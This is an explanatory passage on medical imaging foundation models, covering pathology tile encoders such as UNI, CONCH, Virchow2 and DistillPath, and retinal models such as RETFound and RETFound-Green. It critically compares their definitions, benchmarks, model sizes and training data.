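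*h* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = exp(*s*(*z*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*z*ⱼ))

Here *s* is a learned score for how much a tile matters, and a linear classifier turns *h* into a prediction. Suppose 50 of a slide's 10,000 tiles contain tumour. A plain average would give those tiles 0.5% of the weight, so the tumour would barely affect the result. If *s* is 6 points higher for the tumour tiles than for the rest, they get about two-thirds of the weight.

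Researchers train the score and the classifier, usually with the encoder fixed, on slides with one label each, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", so nobody has to mark where the tumour is. Learning from slide-level labels in this way is called multiple instance learning. *A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model* (Xiong, Chen and Sung, 2025) describes its simplest form, in which a slide is positive if at least one of its tiles is.

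Users of a pathology foundation model thus do not have to teach a network what tissue looks like, but they still need labelled slides and a separate aggregator for each new question. The weighted average also leaves out where the tiles lie in relation to one another, so some developers pretrain the aggregator as well. Prov-GigaPath, from Microsoft and the US hospital group Providence, comes with a second network of 85 million parameters that processes all of a slide's tiles together. But when Neidlinger and colleagues tested four models of this type, the original tile embeddings consistently did better than the versions that the second network had processed.

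### Which models count

Encoders that do this job differ greatly in size and training data. Most of the figures below come from Xiong and colleagues. Those for H-optimus-1 come from Bioptimus, which built the model, and those for DistillPath come from *DistillPath* (Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva, 2026).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Slides | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTransPath | 2022 | 28 million | 32,220 | 15.6 million |
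| UNI | 2024 | 307 million | 100,426 | 100 million |
| CONCH | 2024 | 86 million | 21,442 | 16 million, plus 1.17 million image–caption pairs |
| Prov-GigaPath | 2024 | 1.13 billion | 171,189 | 1.4 billion |
| Virchow2 | 2024 | 632 million | 3.1 million | not given |
| H-optimus-1 | 2025 | 1.1 billion | over 1 million | billions |
| DistillPath, best version | 2026 | 22 million | 6,000 in its final training | 12.8 million |

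Virchow2's developers used 146 times as many slides as CONCH's developers, and an encoder seven times as large. Some developers in 2026 are not trying to increase both. Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026) present their successors to Prov-GigaPath as "efficient" foundation models in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*. The developers of another new model, GenBio-PathFM, used software to select varied tissue for training, according to *Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN*.

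In *A new era in computational pathology*, Chanda, Aryal and colleagues (2026) say that a foundation model must be pretrained by self-supervision, with the aim of learning a general representation rather than performing one task. The data must be large and diverse, with tissue from different organs. The model should also be large, typically with parameters "on the scale of millions".

Of the models they name, those that learn from images alone are CTransPath, Phikon, UNI, Virchow, Virchow2 and its larger version Virchow2G, RudolfV, Hibou, BEPH, PLUTO, PathoDuet, and the models that Campanella's group built at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Those that combine images with text are Prov-GigaPath, CONCH, PLIP, PRISM, PathChat, and the pair PathCLIP and PathAsst. GPFM, which learned partly by imitating models of both kinds, is listed separately.

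The size requirement in this scheme, parameters on the scale of millions, excludes almost nothing. Even DenseNet, which Tizhoosh ruled out, meets it with 7 million. The scheme mainly excludes models through its self-supervision requirement, which Chanda and colleagues apply loosely. They include PLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote, and PLUTO, whose entry mentions more than four million annotations by pathologists.

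Xiong and colleagues define pathology foundation models as networks pretrained on extensive pathology data and usable for diverse tasks without retraining. They do not require self-supervision, and they include CHIEF, whose developers pretrained it with labels for the organ each slide came from. CHIEF has 1.2 million parameters, the fewest in the survey, while Virchow2G has the most, about 1,600 times as many. But CHIEF only aggregates embeddings from CTransPath, so the complete system has about 30 million parameters.

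### Patient matching at the Mayo Clinic

The dispute over the label in pathology goes back to a short paper, *When is a Foundation Model a Foundation Model*, in which Alfasly, Nejat and colleagues (2023) tested whether three foundation models produced better embeddings of tissue than two smaller networks did. Tizhoosh was the senior author, and the paper defines foundation models much as his own article does.

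The three foundation models were CLIP and two versions of it fine-tuned on medical material. BiomedCLIP was fine-tuned on 15 million captioned biomedical images from online sources, and PLIP on 208,414 pathology images with text, most of them from Twitter. Each model has roughly 100 million parameters.

The smaller networks had learned from slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of about 30,000 slides. KimiaNet, a DenseNet, learned from labelled slides. DinoSSLPath, a small vision transformer (a transformer for images), learned by self-supervision.

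The task was patient matching. Given one patient's slide, software finds the most similar slides from other patients, whose diagnoses may then help with the first. Alfasly and colleagues picked a set of representative tiles from each slide and measured the distance between slides *A* and *B* as

*d*(*A*, *B*) = median over tiles *a* in *A* of [ smallest distance from *z*ₐ to any tile embedding in *B* ]

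For each tile in the first slide, the software found the closest tile in the second. It then took the median of those distances so that a few odd tiles would not dominate. The team held out each patient in turn and predicted the diagnosis from the nearest slide, or by majority vote among the nearest three or five. They trained no aggregator, so the results depended directly on the embeddings.

They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

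F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores in the table are percentages. For liver, skin and colorectal tissue, each figure averages the results for one, three and five neighbours. The breast figures use only the nearest slide.

| Data | PLIP | BiomedCLIP | CLIP | DinoSSLPath | KimiaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, 16 types, 73 patients | 45 | 39 | 33 | 55 | 56 |
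| Fatty liver disease, 3 classes, 324 patients | 62 | 64 | 53 | 69 | 65 |
| Skin cancer, 4 classes, 660 patients | 65 | 63 | 65 | 68 | 72 |
| Colorectal polyps, 3 classes, 209 patients | 60 | 56 | 53 | 61 | 60 |
| Published average, four internal datasets | 60 ± 6 | 59 ± 8 | 55 ± 10 | 65 ± 5 | 65 ± 6 |
| Average, two public datasets | 74 | 79 | 77 | 82 | 80 |

The public datasets were DigestPath, which has two sets of digestive tract images, and WSSS4LUAD, which has lung cancer images. Alfasly and colleagues printed PLIP's public average as 79.1, but its three scores (84.1, 90.8 and 47.4) average 74.1. The corrected average is lower than the original CLIP's. DinoSSLPath had the highest score on all three public sets. KimiaNet's public average was less than one point above BiomedCLIP's, and BiomedCLIP scored higher on lung cancer.

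Alfasly and colleagues concluded that models "labeled as 'foundational'" may not perform as well as conventional ones trained on better data. They proposed that a model deserves to be called a foundation model when it generalizes and gives anatomically reliable representations of tissue.

The ± figures in PLIP's 60 ± 6 and KimiaNet's 65 ± 6 show how much each model's scores varied across datasets and voting rules, which mostly reflects how hard each problem was. They are not margins of error. The two ranges overlap, but comparing the models problem by problem is more informative, and it favours the smaller networks. DinoSSLPath beat all three foundation models on nine of the ten internal scores, and KimiaNet beat PLIP on eight. However, the ten scores come from only four groups of patients, and for colorectal polyps the lead over PLIP was about a point.

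The smaller networks probably did produce better embeddings for this task, but the comparison cannot show why, because they differed from the others in size, design, training method and training data. Alfasly and colleagues thought the data explained the result. If they are right, clinical slides are better training material for pathology than pictures from the web, but that would do little to settle whether a foundation model has to be large. KimiaNet may also have had an advantage because it was trained on diagnosis labels and the test matched patients by diagnosis. Tizhoosh had helped develop both KimiaNet and the search method.

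The argument has a further problem, because DinoSSLPath, which makes up half of the "conventional" side of the comparison, may itself be a foundation model. Its developers pretrained it by self-supervision on tissue from many kinds of cancer, and other researchers have since adapted it to dozens of tasks, so it meets the Stanford definition if breadth within pathology is enough. Neidlinger and colleagues count it among their 19 foundation models, and Ochi and colleagues list a model from Lunit, the company behind DinoSSLPath, among theirs.

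A test of one task also cannot show whether a model belongs to a class defined by a range of tasks. CLIP and its descendants can match an image with a written description, which neither KimiaNet nor DinoSSLPath can do. The proposal to call a model a foundation model only if its results are reliable makes sense as advice to a hospital choosing software, but as a definition it would make a model's status depend on which rivals and diseases the testers happened to include.

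### Detection, biomarkers and the 22-million-parameter encoder

Campanella and colleagues offered a better test of the effect of size, because most of their encoders had learned from clinical slides by similar self-supervised methods. They collected slides from two New York hospital systems, Mount Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering, and set 20 tasks. Nine were to detect disease, and eleven were to predict response to treatment or biomarkers (measurable traits of a tumour, such as mutations, that can guide treatment). For each task and encoder, they trained an aggregator on 80% of the slides and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits.

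On detection, every encoder scored above 0.9, where guessing would score 0.5. The group's own 22-million-parameter encoder did about as well as Prov-GigaPath, which is some fifty times as large, and the group found no sign that detection improved with model size. But with scores that high, a better encoder could not have scored much higher. The small encoder may also have been helped by its training slides, which came from Mount Sinai, as did the slides for all nine detection tasks. The team made sure that no slide appeared in both sets.

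Larger models tended to be better at predicting biomarkers. UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath beat the two Mount Sinai encoders, which have 22 and 86 million parameters, at predicting whether breast cancers had high levels of the protein HER2. UNI and Prov-GigaPath were also consistently better at predicting mutations in lung cancer. For several other breast cancer biomarkers, larger models did no better.

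Another possible explanation for the lung results is the amount of lung tissue in each encoder's training data. Prov-GigaPath was trained on roughly 77,000 lung slides and UNI on about 10,000, but the Mount Sinai encoders on only about 1,000. Virchow, with 632 million parameters, did no better than the small encoders on these mutations, which suggests that the amount of lung tissue mattered more than model size. No encoder did well at predicting which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy, with UNI scoring highest at 0.6.

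Models trained with more compute did not consistently perform better either. The 22-million-parameter encoder trained for 424 hours on 12 graphics processors, and UNI trained for 32 hours on 32. Campanella and colleagues count an hour on the small encoder's processors, which have half the memory, as half an hour on UNI's. By that measure, UNI needed about 1,000 hours of processor time and the small encoder about 2,500, even though UNI has 14 times as many parameters and did better on biomarkers on average.

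### CONCH and Virchow2

Neidlinger and colleagues had not built any of the models they compared, so no model had the advantage of being tested by its own developers. They tested the models on 31 tasks involving cancers of the lung, bowel, stomach and breast, using 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients. They trained the aggregators on TCGA slides and tested them on patients from other collections, none of which had been used to train any of the encoders.

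CONCH came first with an average of 0.711, followed by Virchow2 with 0.709. Prov-GigaPath and DinoSSLPath averaged 0.69, UNI 0.68, BiomedCLIP 0.66 and PLIP 0.64. Of the 29 binary classification tasks, CONCH was significantly better than Virchow2 on five and significantly worse on six, so the two performed on par. When positive cases were rare, Prov-GigaPath led with 0.74, against 0.72 for CONCH. The largest encoder may therefore have an advantage on such tasks, though all the models did noticeably worse when their aggregators were trained on few patients.

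The ranking supports part of what Alfasly and colleagues found. DinoSSLPath again beat BiomedCLIP and PLIP, this time on different patients and in another laboratory. But CONCH, which also learned from images and captions, beat DinoSSLPath, so learning from captions was evidently not why BiomedCLIP and PLIP did worse. CONCH's developers used 1.17 million image-caption pairs, compared with BiomedCLIP's 15 million, but theirs concerned pathology and they had cleaned them carefully.

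CONCH's 1.17 million image-caption pairs cannot be compared directly with Virchow2's 3.1 million slides, because each slide holds thousands of tiles. CONCH's image encoder was also trained on 16 million tiles before it was trained on any captions. It is fairer to compare CONCH's 21,442 slides with Virchow2's 3.1 million, which makes the tie more striking. But the tie does not show that the extra slides were wasted, because the captions gave CONCH a kind of information that Virchow2 lacked.

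Neidlinger and colleagues also correlated the performance of the image-only encoders with the numbers of training slides, patients and tissue sites. The correlations ran from 0.29 to 0.74, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Only two were statistically significant, both for tasks about the visible form of the tissue (0.73 for patients and 0.74 for tissue sites). The team did not adjust for making nine comparisons, one for each of the three measures on each of three types of task. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

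They conclude that diversity of data matters more than volume. The correlations only weakly support this, since the number of patients is partly a measure of volume and its correlation was almost exactly as strong as that for the number of tissue sites. The Panakeia models are evidence against both explanations. According to an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024), one was trained on 1,000 slides of bowel cancer and the other on 5,000 of breast cancer. Used together, they averaged 0.68, the same as UNI, which was trained on 100,426 slides from 20 major types of tissue. The breast model even gave average results on lung cancer, which was not in its training data.

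### A small encoder with a large teacher

All these comparisons involve encoders that different groups trained in different ways. Kaspar and colleagues held the small encoder's design fixed and tested how close it could come to much larger ones by imitating them. In August 2026 they released DistillPath, a family of four encoders with 22 million parameters each.

They started from an existing encoder that Aben, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large-Scale Training of Pathology Foundation Models*, had trained on public TCGA slides. They showed the same tile to this student and to a frozen teacher, and adjusted the student to reduce

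error = 1 − cos(*g*(*z*ₛ), *z*ₜ)

where *z*ₛ and *z*ₜ are the student's and the teacher's embeddings and *g* is a small network that converts the student's 384 numbers to the length of the teacher's list. The error is zero when the two point in the same direction. Further terms made the student reproduce how the teacher arranged different tiles relative to one another, and what it registered in each part of a tile. Each run used 6,000 slides and took about a day on a single consumer graphics card.

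The best student was trained to imitate Virchow2, which has 29 times as many parameters. On EVA, a set of seven tasks in classifying tiles and outlining cells, this training raised the average score from the starting encoder's 0.764 to 0.795, closing two-thirds of the gap to Virchow2's 0.810.

Much of that gain came from one task, classifying breast tumours in the BreakHis dataset, where the student's score rose from 0.720 to 0.849 and passed its teacher's. Without BreakHis, the student averages 0.786, the starting encoder 0.771 and Virchow2 0.809, so imitation closed only about 40% of the gap. The student also loses its lead over GPFM (303 million parameters) and H0-mini (86 million).

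The large encoders kept a clearer advantage at predicting gene activity from tissue images. On HEST, a benchmark that scores these predictions by their correlation with measured values, the starting encoder scored 0.349, the student 0.371 and Virchow2 0.398. H-optimus-0, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored highest, at 0.415. A different DistillPath student, with H0-mini as its teacher, reached 0.387. H-optimus-0 was the largest of the four teachers but produced the weakest student on EVA.

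The practical benefit of the small encoder is speed. On the graphics card that Kaspar and colleagues used, it processes 7,994 tiles a second, while Virchow2 processes 300. A slide with 9,500 tiles would take the small encoder a little over a second and Virchow2 about half a minute. On a laptop, the times are 24 seconds and 12 minutes. These times exclude opening the slide and cutting the tiles.

DistillPath shows that an encoder with 22 million parameters can do much of what pathology software needs. Like any distilled model, it required a larger one first, in this case trained on 3.1 million slides. Kaspar and colleagues ran each distillation once and tested the results on tiles and small regions, so nobody yet knows how the smaller model would perform on the slide-level biomarker tasks where Campanella and colleagues found that larger models did better.

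### Five million slides

In the same article in which he ruled out DenseNet, Tizhoosh estimated how much data a real foundation model for pathology would need. He began with CLIP's 400 million pairs of images and captions. His search software typically picks about 80 representative patches from a slide, and he assumed that each patch could serve as one image to go with the slide's report:

400,000,000 pairs ÷ 80 patches per slide = 5,000,000 slides

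Each slide would come with its report, and where possible with laboratory results, radiology and genetic data. TCGA, the largest public collection at the time, had barely 40,000 slides.

The estimate depends on the comparison with CLIP. OpenAI used 400 million pairs, but nobody had established that as a minimum. CLIP also had to cover everything people photograph, whereas tissue under two stains is a much narrower subject. Both points suggest that five million is too high. The figure of 80 patches suggests that five million is too low. Patches from one slide show the same patient and the same stain, and they would all share one report, so they are much less useful than 80 separate pairs.

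Later models give more direct evidence. CONCH came first in Neidlinger and colleagues' benchmark after training on 0.3% as many image-text pairs as CLIP. Some encoders that learn from images alone have needed very few slides. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues, 2025) describes Midnight-12k, an encoder trained on about 12,000 slides. In Kaspar and colleagues' tests, it averaged 0.799 on EVA, only 0.011 behind Virchow2, which was trained on about 260 times as many slides. But Midnight-12k has 1.1 billion parameters, so it is not evidence that a model can perform well with both little data and few parameters.

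More training data still helps. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a General-Purpose Foundation Model for Computational Pathology*, call improvement with larger datasets a "pivotal characteristic" of foundation models, and they tested whether UNI has it. They trained the same design on 1,404, 21,444 and 100,426 slides, then had each version sort slides into 43 types of cancer. Accuracy rose by 4.2% with the first increase in data and 3.7% with the second. The second increase was proportionally smaller, so the gain per doubling of data grew from about 1.1% to 1.7%. A smaller version of UNI levelled off after 21,444 slides, so in this experiment only the larger encoder benefited from the additional slides.

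Chen and colleagues' result is the best evidence for the view that pathology models should be large, because they changed one thing at a time. But they tested only one family of models, and the test slides came from a hospital that had also supplied training slides. Xiong and colleagues also report that performance across the field is still rising slowly with both data and model size, with no clear plateau.

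Tizhoosh also called for high-quality clinical data in place of images scraped from the internet, and that demand has held up better than his threshold of five million. PLIP and BiomedCLIP, which relied on online material, finished near the bottom of Neidlinger and colleagues' ranking. The threshold has since been met by Atlas 2, which appeared in January 2026 and was trained on 5.5 million slides. Tizhoosh's own institution helped to build it. If a foundation model had to meet the threshold, Atlas 2 would qualify, but none of the models in Chanda and colleagues' list would.

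## Retinal imaging: one organ, many tasks

Eye clinics take two main kinds of picture of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. A fundus photograph shows its surface in colour, including the blood vessels and the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build a cross-section showing the layers of tissue and any fluid or deposits between them.

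Retinal images can reveal disease elsewhere in the body. The optic nerve and the inner layers of the retina belong to the central nervous system, and researchers have linked changes in them to dementia. Diabetes and high blood pressure damage the retina's small vessels much as they damage vessels in the heart, brain and kidneys, and a camera can record the retina's vessels without surgery. Researchers call the study of general health through the eye "oculomics". A model that works only on retinal images could be useful to cardiologists and neurologists as well as eye doctors, so the retina is perhaps the best case for calling a single-organ model broad.

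### How RETFound learns

The best-known attempt is RETFound, which Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*. They assembled 904,170 fundus photographs and 736,442 OCT scans without diagnostic labels. Most came from 37,401 people with diabetes who attended Moorfields Eye Hospital in London between 2000 and 2022, with an average of about 39 images each. The team trained one model on the photographs and another on the scans, so neither was trained on all of the 1.6 million images usually quoted.

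In pretraining, the software takes a random crop of an image, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 196 square patches. It then hides 75% of the patches in a photograph, leaving 49 visible, or 85% of those in an OCT scan, leaving about 29. A vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, the encoder, turns the visible patches into lists of 1,024 numbers. A smaller transformer, the decoder, uses those lists to predict the pixels of the hidden patches. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

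error = average over the hidden patches of (predicted pixel − real pixel)²

Researchers call this design a masked autoencoder. To fill in a missing stretch of blood vessel, the network has to encode how vessels branch and where they run. RETFound could still reconstruct the optic nerve and the large vessels when three-quarters of a photograph was hidden.

Zhou and colleagues started with a masked autoencoder that others had trained on the roughly 1.4 million everyday photographs in ImageNet, then trained it further on retinal images for 800 passes. The retinal training took about two weeks on eight Nvidia A100s, processors built for data centres.

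Adapting the model takes much less computation. The user discards the decoder, attaches a small classifier to the encoder and fine-tunes both on labelled images. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images takes about 70 minutes on one modest processor.

### From eye disease to heart failure

Zhou and colleagues compared RETFound with three models of the same design that differed only in their pretraining. One was pretrained on about 14 million labelled everyday photographs, one on ImageNet's photographs without labels, and one on retinal images alone. For all scores below, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

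The first group of tasks was diagnosis, on eight public datasets, and RETFound generally scored highest. On three datasets for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, it scored 0.943, 0.822 and 0.884. The second group was prognosis. The model had to predict whether patients with "wet" macular degeneration in one eye would develop it in the other within a year. This form of the disease destroys central vision. RETFound scored 0.862 from photographs, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up.

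The last group of tasks was to predict, from a retinal image, who would develop a disease elsewhere in the body within three years. Using photographs, RETFound scored 0.794 for heart failure, 0.754 for stroke, 0.737 for heart attack and 0.669 for Parkinson's disease. It outperformed all three comparison models on all four diseases, and for heart failure and heart attack it did so even with a tenth of the labels.

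These scores are too low for diagnosis. For heart attacks, RETFound identified 70% of future cases and correctly ruled out 67% of the other patients. If 20 people in a group of 1,000 were going to have a heart attack, a test that accurate would correctly flag 14 of them and wrongly flag about 323 others. Performance also fell on people from elsewhere, with the stroke score dropping by 0.16 on UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers.

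Age is another complication because older people have more heart attacks and their retinas look older. When the comparison group averaged 5.3 years younger than the heart-attack patients, a formula using age alone scored 0.63, better than both models pretrained only on everyday photographs. Zhou and colleagues then used comparison groups closer in age to the patients, and RETFound's score held steady, which suggests that it was detecting more than age.

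Zhou and colleagues define a foundation model as a large model trained on "a vast quantity of unlabelled data at scale" that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They cite the Stanford report, but their requirements for size and unlabelled data are stricter than the report's. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* (2024), by members of the same group, puts more weight on scale, diverse data and the number of uses. Chia, Antaki and colleagues note there that Google researchers had pretrained a model on fundus photographs a year earlier, in a project called REMEDIS, but had tested it on only one retinal task. RETFound's developers tested theirs on 13.

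The 13 tasks cover an unusually wide range of medical questions for one organ, but the answer is always a category for a whole image. Chia and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the same training to also suit tasks such as outlining a lesion. The case for RETFound's breadth therefore depends mainly on its predictions about the heart and brain, where its scores are lowest.

### RETFound-Green

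*Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* (Engelmann and Bernabeu, 2025) tested how much of RETFound's scale was necessary. DERETFound's developers had already tried to use less data. They used only 150,786 real photographs, but they also trained an image generator and had it produce more than a million artificial ones. Generating those images took about as much computing as all of RETFound's training.

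Engelmann and Bernabeu instead changed the training task. They made two copies of an existing vision transformer and froze one. The frozen copy receives a clean retinal image, and the other receives the same image with noise added and up to a third of its patches blanked out. Training adjusts the second copy to reduce

error = average of (output for the damaged image − frozen copy's output for the clean image)²

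The network thus learns to reconstruct embeddings rather than pixels. Engelmann and Bernabeu suspect that this suits retinal images, where a few tiny spots can separate a diseased eye from a healthy one. If a hidden patch probably contains small haemorrhages in unknown positions, the safest guess for its pixels is an average of the possibilities, a smooth patch with no haemorrhages. An average of the possible embeddings might still encode that haemorrhages are likely. The researchers did not test this conjecture in detail.

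RETFound-Green is a much smaller transformer, with about 22 million parameters. Training it took eight hours on a gaming graphics card. Engelmann and Bernabeu estimate that this equals 0.27 days on one A100 GPU, compared with 112 days for RETFound. At cloud prices, the training would have cost under $100, versus about $10,000 for RETFound.

Engelmann and Bernabeu then fitted linear probes to the embeddings of all three models on six datasets from several countries. One dataset showed the eyes of premature babies, a group absent from all three models' pretraining data. RETFound-Green had 36 statistically significant wins, DERETFound 11 and RETFound 7. When the probes were fitted in one country and tested in another, using data from India, Brazil and France, RETFound-Green had 41 wins, DERETFound 17 and RETFound 6.

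Those counts show which model tended to score higher, but give little indication of the margin. For each comparison, Engelmann and Bernabeu drew 100 random resamples of the test images, scored the best two models on each, and ran a significance test on the 100 pairs of scores. But all the resamples come from the same patients, and drawing more resamples would eventually make even a trivial gap significant. A model that scored higher in only 65 of the 100 could easily be counted as the winner.

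Linear probing may also have put RETFound at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it for fine-tuning. Engelmann and Bernabeu checked this on three datasets by comparing RETFound-Green, still with only a linear probe, to fine-tuned versions of RETFound that its developers had released. RETFound-Green had 11 significant wins and RETFound had 9. Nearly a draw is an impressive result for the smaller model, since each of its probes has 385 adjustable numbers and the fine-tuned RETFound has 303 million.

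Engelmann and Bernabeu claim only that RETFound-Green is not systematically worse, and they warn that the ranking could change on other datasets, since none of theirs came from Africa. They want future comparisons to include disease progression and more severity grading, and they lacked the resources to test whether their method improves with scale. They also report no tests on heart failure, heart attack or stroke, the tasks that provide the strongest evidence of RETFound's breadth.

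### Counting the everyday photographs

The totals of 75,000 and 904,170 include only retinal images. As with SAM, the count changes if it includes the data used to train the starting weights. RETFound and DERETFound both started from the masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, while RETFound-Green started from DINOv2, a general image encoder from Meta. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million everyday photographs, according to Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior …?*.

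| | RETFound (photographs) | DERETFound | RETFound-Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real retinal images | 904,170 | 150,786 | 75,000 |
| Artificial retinal images | none | over 1 million | none |
| Everyday photographs behind the starting weights | about 1.4 million | about 1.4 million | 142 million |
| All real images | about 2.3 million | about 1.6 million | about 142 million |
| A100 days, retinal stage only | 112 | 163 | 0.27 |

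RETFound-Green relies on about 60 times as much training data as RETFound by the full count, but only a twelfth as much by the headline count. The computing figures also leave out the training of DINOv2 and of the ImageNet model. Meta distilled the small version of DINOv2 from a model with about a billion parameters, so RETFound-Green's small size also depends partly on a large model.

Engelmann and Bernabeu explain where their starting weights came from, and for many readers the count of retinal images alone is the useful one. Anyone can download DINOv2, so a laboratory repeating their work needs only 75,000 retinal images and a graphics card. The full count, which includes DINOv2's training images, matters when people cite RETFound-Green as evidence that a foundation model needs little data. RETFound-Green shows that a model can need little *retinal* data if someone else has already trained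 it on an enormous number of other images.

It also raises the possibility that DINOv2 accounts for most of the performance. The main comparison included only retinal models, so it does not show how well DINOv2 would have done without retinal pretraining. Hou and colleagues, whose team included several of RETFound's developers, supply some of the missing evidence. They fine-tuned three sizes of DINOv2 without that pretraining, using the same procedure as RETFound's developers.

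| Task | RETFound | DINOv2 (version) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, MESSIDOR-2 dataset | 0.883 | 0.906 (large) |
| Glaucoma, Glaucoma Fundus dataset | 0.940 | 0.958 (base) |
| Several eye diseases, Retina dataset | 0.846 | 0.892 (large) |
| Heart failure within three years | 0.796 | 0.771 (base) |
| Heart attack within three years | 0.732 | 0.711 (large) |
| Stroke within three years | 0.754 | 0.714 (base) |

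DINOv2 was generally better at detecting eye disease, and RETFound was better at predicting disease elsewhere in the body. Parameter count cannot explain DINOv2's lead on eye disease, because its large version has the same 303 million parameters as RETFound and its base version has only 86 million.

The original RETFound experiments had shown a similar split. The runner-up on eye disease was usually the model that had learned from 14 million labelled everyday photographs, while the runner-up on diseases elsewhere in the body was the model that had learned only from retinal images. Zhou and colleagues suggest that signs such as haemorrhages stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a network that has learned to find edges and textures in ordinary pictures can detect them. Signs of heart disease or stroke are subtler, and a network may need to have seen many retinas to detect them.

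RETFound has a real but small advantage on heart and brain conditions. In Hou and colleagues' internal tests, the margin of error on each heart-attack score was about ±0.07, more than three times the gap between the models. RETFound still scored higher on UK Biobank, but its scores there were only 0.674 for heart failure, 0.594 for heart attack and 0.586 for stroke.

### Whether the label predicts better results

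In tests by several groups, retinal foundation models often did not beat ordinary pretrained networks on retinal images.

Du, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound*, compared RETFound with ResNet-50, a much smaller network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They fine-tuned both on 1,770 OCT scans from 110 eyes to recognize five features, such as drusen, the fatty deposits typical of macular degeneration. Given so few eyes, the two were effectively tied. With a separate model for each feature, RETFound averaged 0.80 and ResNet-50 0.78, and with one model for all five, RETFound averaged 0.75 and ResNet-50 0.76.

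RETFound did better when Du and colleagues cut the training set to 30 scans, particularly on a public collection from outside their hospital. However, RETFound's developers had used 109,309 scans from that collection in pretraining, which weakens the result as evidence that retinal pretraining reduces the need for labelled scans. They had not used the collection's labels, but pretraining had exposed RETFound to images that were new to ResNet-50.

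In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) compared versions of RETFound with general networks of 23 to 87 million parameters. The best networks with 27 to 29 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, slightly outperformed RETFound at sorting OCT scans into eight categories (97.96% correct versus 97.29%) and at grading swelling of the central retina (99.24% versus 99.06%). The second gap is four images at most, since the whole dataset has 2,264.

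RETFound scored highest on the hardest task that Isztl and colleagues describe, sorting diabetic retinopathy into five grades of severity, with 71.15% correct. This was a later version of RETFound pretrained with DINOv2's method, so the retinal images and the change of method may both have helped. Isztl and colleagues used one random seed and reported each model's best score on the validation data, so small differences are unreliable. Their clearest finding is that pretraining of some kind helped on every task, by 5 to 18 percentage points over training from scratch.

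General chatbots can now do some of this work without fine-tuning. *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues, 2026) used 516 fundus photographs, of which 348 showed diabetic retinopathy, so labeling every photograph as diseased would be right 67% of the time.

| Model | How used | Correct |
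|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP, medical image encoder | fine-tuned | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, general chatbot | prompt only | 88.5% |
| RETFound | linear probe | 86.8% |
| Vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet | fine-tuned | 85.7% |
| Vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet | linear probe | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.2, general chatbot | prompt only | 77.9% |
| RETFound | fine-tuned | 77.1% |

Fine-tuned RETFound did significantly worse than a transformer of the same type pretrained without retinal images. With a linear probe, RETFound matched that transformer, so the form of adaptation mattered more than the retinal pretraining. When Nouyed and colleagues tested the fine-tuned RETFound on a second dataset, it classified almost every eye as diseased, including more than 99% of the healthy ones. MedSigLIP, the best of the medical models, also dropped, to 80.2%.

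The 516 photographs provide little data for fine-tuning, and Nouyed and colleagues mostly adjusted only the last two of the network's 24 layers. The dataset has also been public for years, so its images could have been in the chatbots' training data. The results are better evidence that RETFound can fail when labels are few than that chatbots now outperform specialist models in general.

RETFound's uneven results may be partly due to its training method, masked autoencoding. In *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging*, Gong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied photographs that cover about 80% of the retina. They divided each photograph into 25 patches, passed these through a frozen encoder and combined the embeddings by a weighted average, as pathology software does with tiles. Three of the encoders had the same design and were trained on the same ImageNet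 photographs, but with different training tasks. Of these, the masked autoencoder did worst at grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, and it improved most when Gong and colleagues fine-tuned its final layer. If the same holds for ordinary fundus photographs, RETFound-Green's large lead under linear probing is partly due to starting from DINOv2, and its near-tie with fine-tuned RETFound is the fairer result.

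Gong and colleagues also tested an encoder pretrained on about 100,000 retinal images of the same kind as those in the test. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with expert grades and 0 is chance, it scored 0.32, while DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, scored 0.86. On a smaller dataset, where it only had to separate milder from more serious disease, the retinal encoder did no better than guessing. It was smaller than the other encoders, was pretrained on far fewer images and was itself a masked autoencoder, so these results do not show that retinal images make poor training data. Gong and colleagues left out RETFound because its developers had trained it on other kinds of image.

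Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) critically review some of this evidence in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* and conclude that RETFound's advantage is clearest when labels are scarce and narrows or disappears when they are plentiful. *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective …?* (Yew, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which they cite for the result with plentiful labels, found ImageNet-pretrained networks largely comparable to RETFound on eye disease. The advantage with scarce labels is less certain for eye disease, because Hou and colleagues found that DINOv2 generally matched or beat RETFound there even with a tenth of the labels, although RETFound kept its advantage on heart and brain disease.

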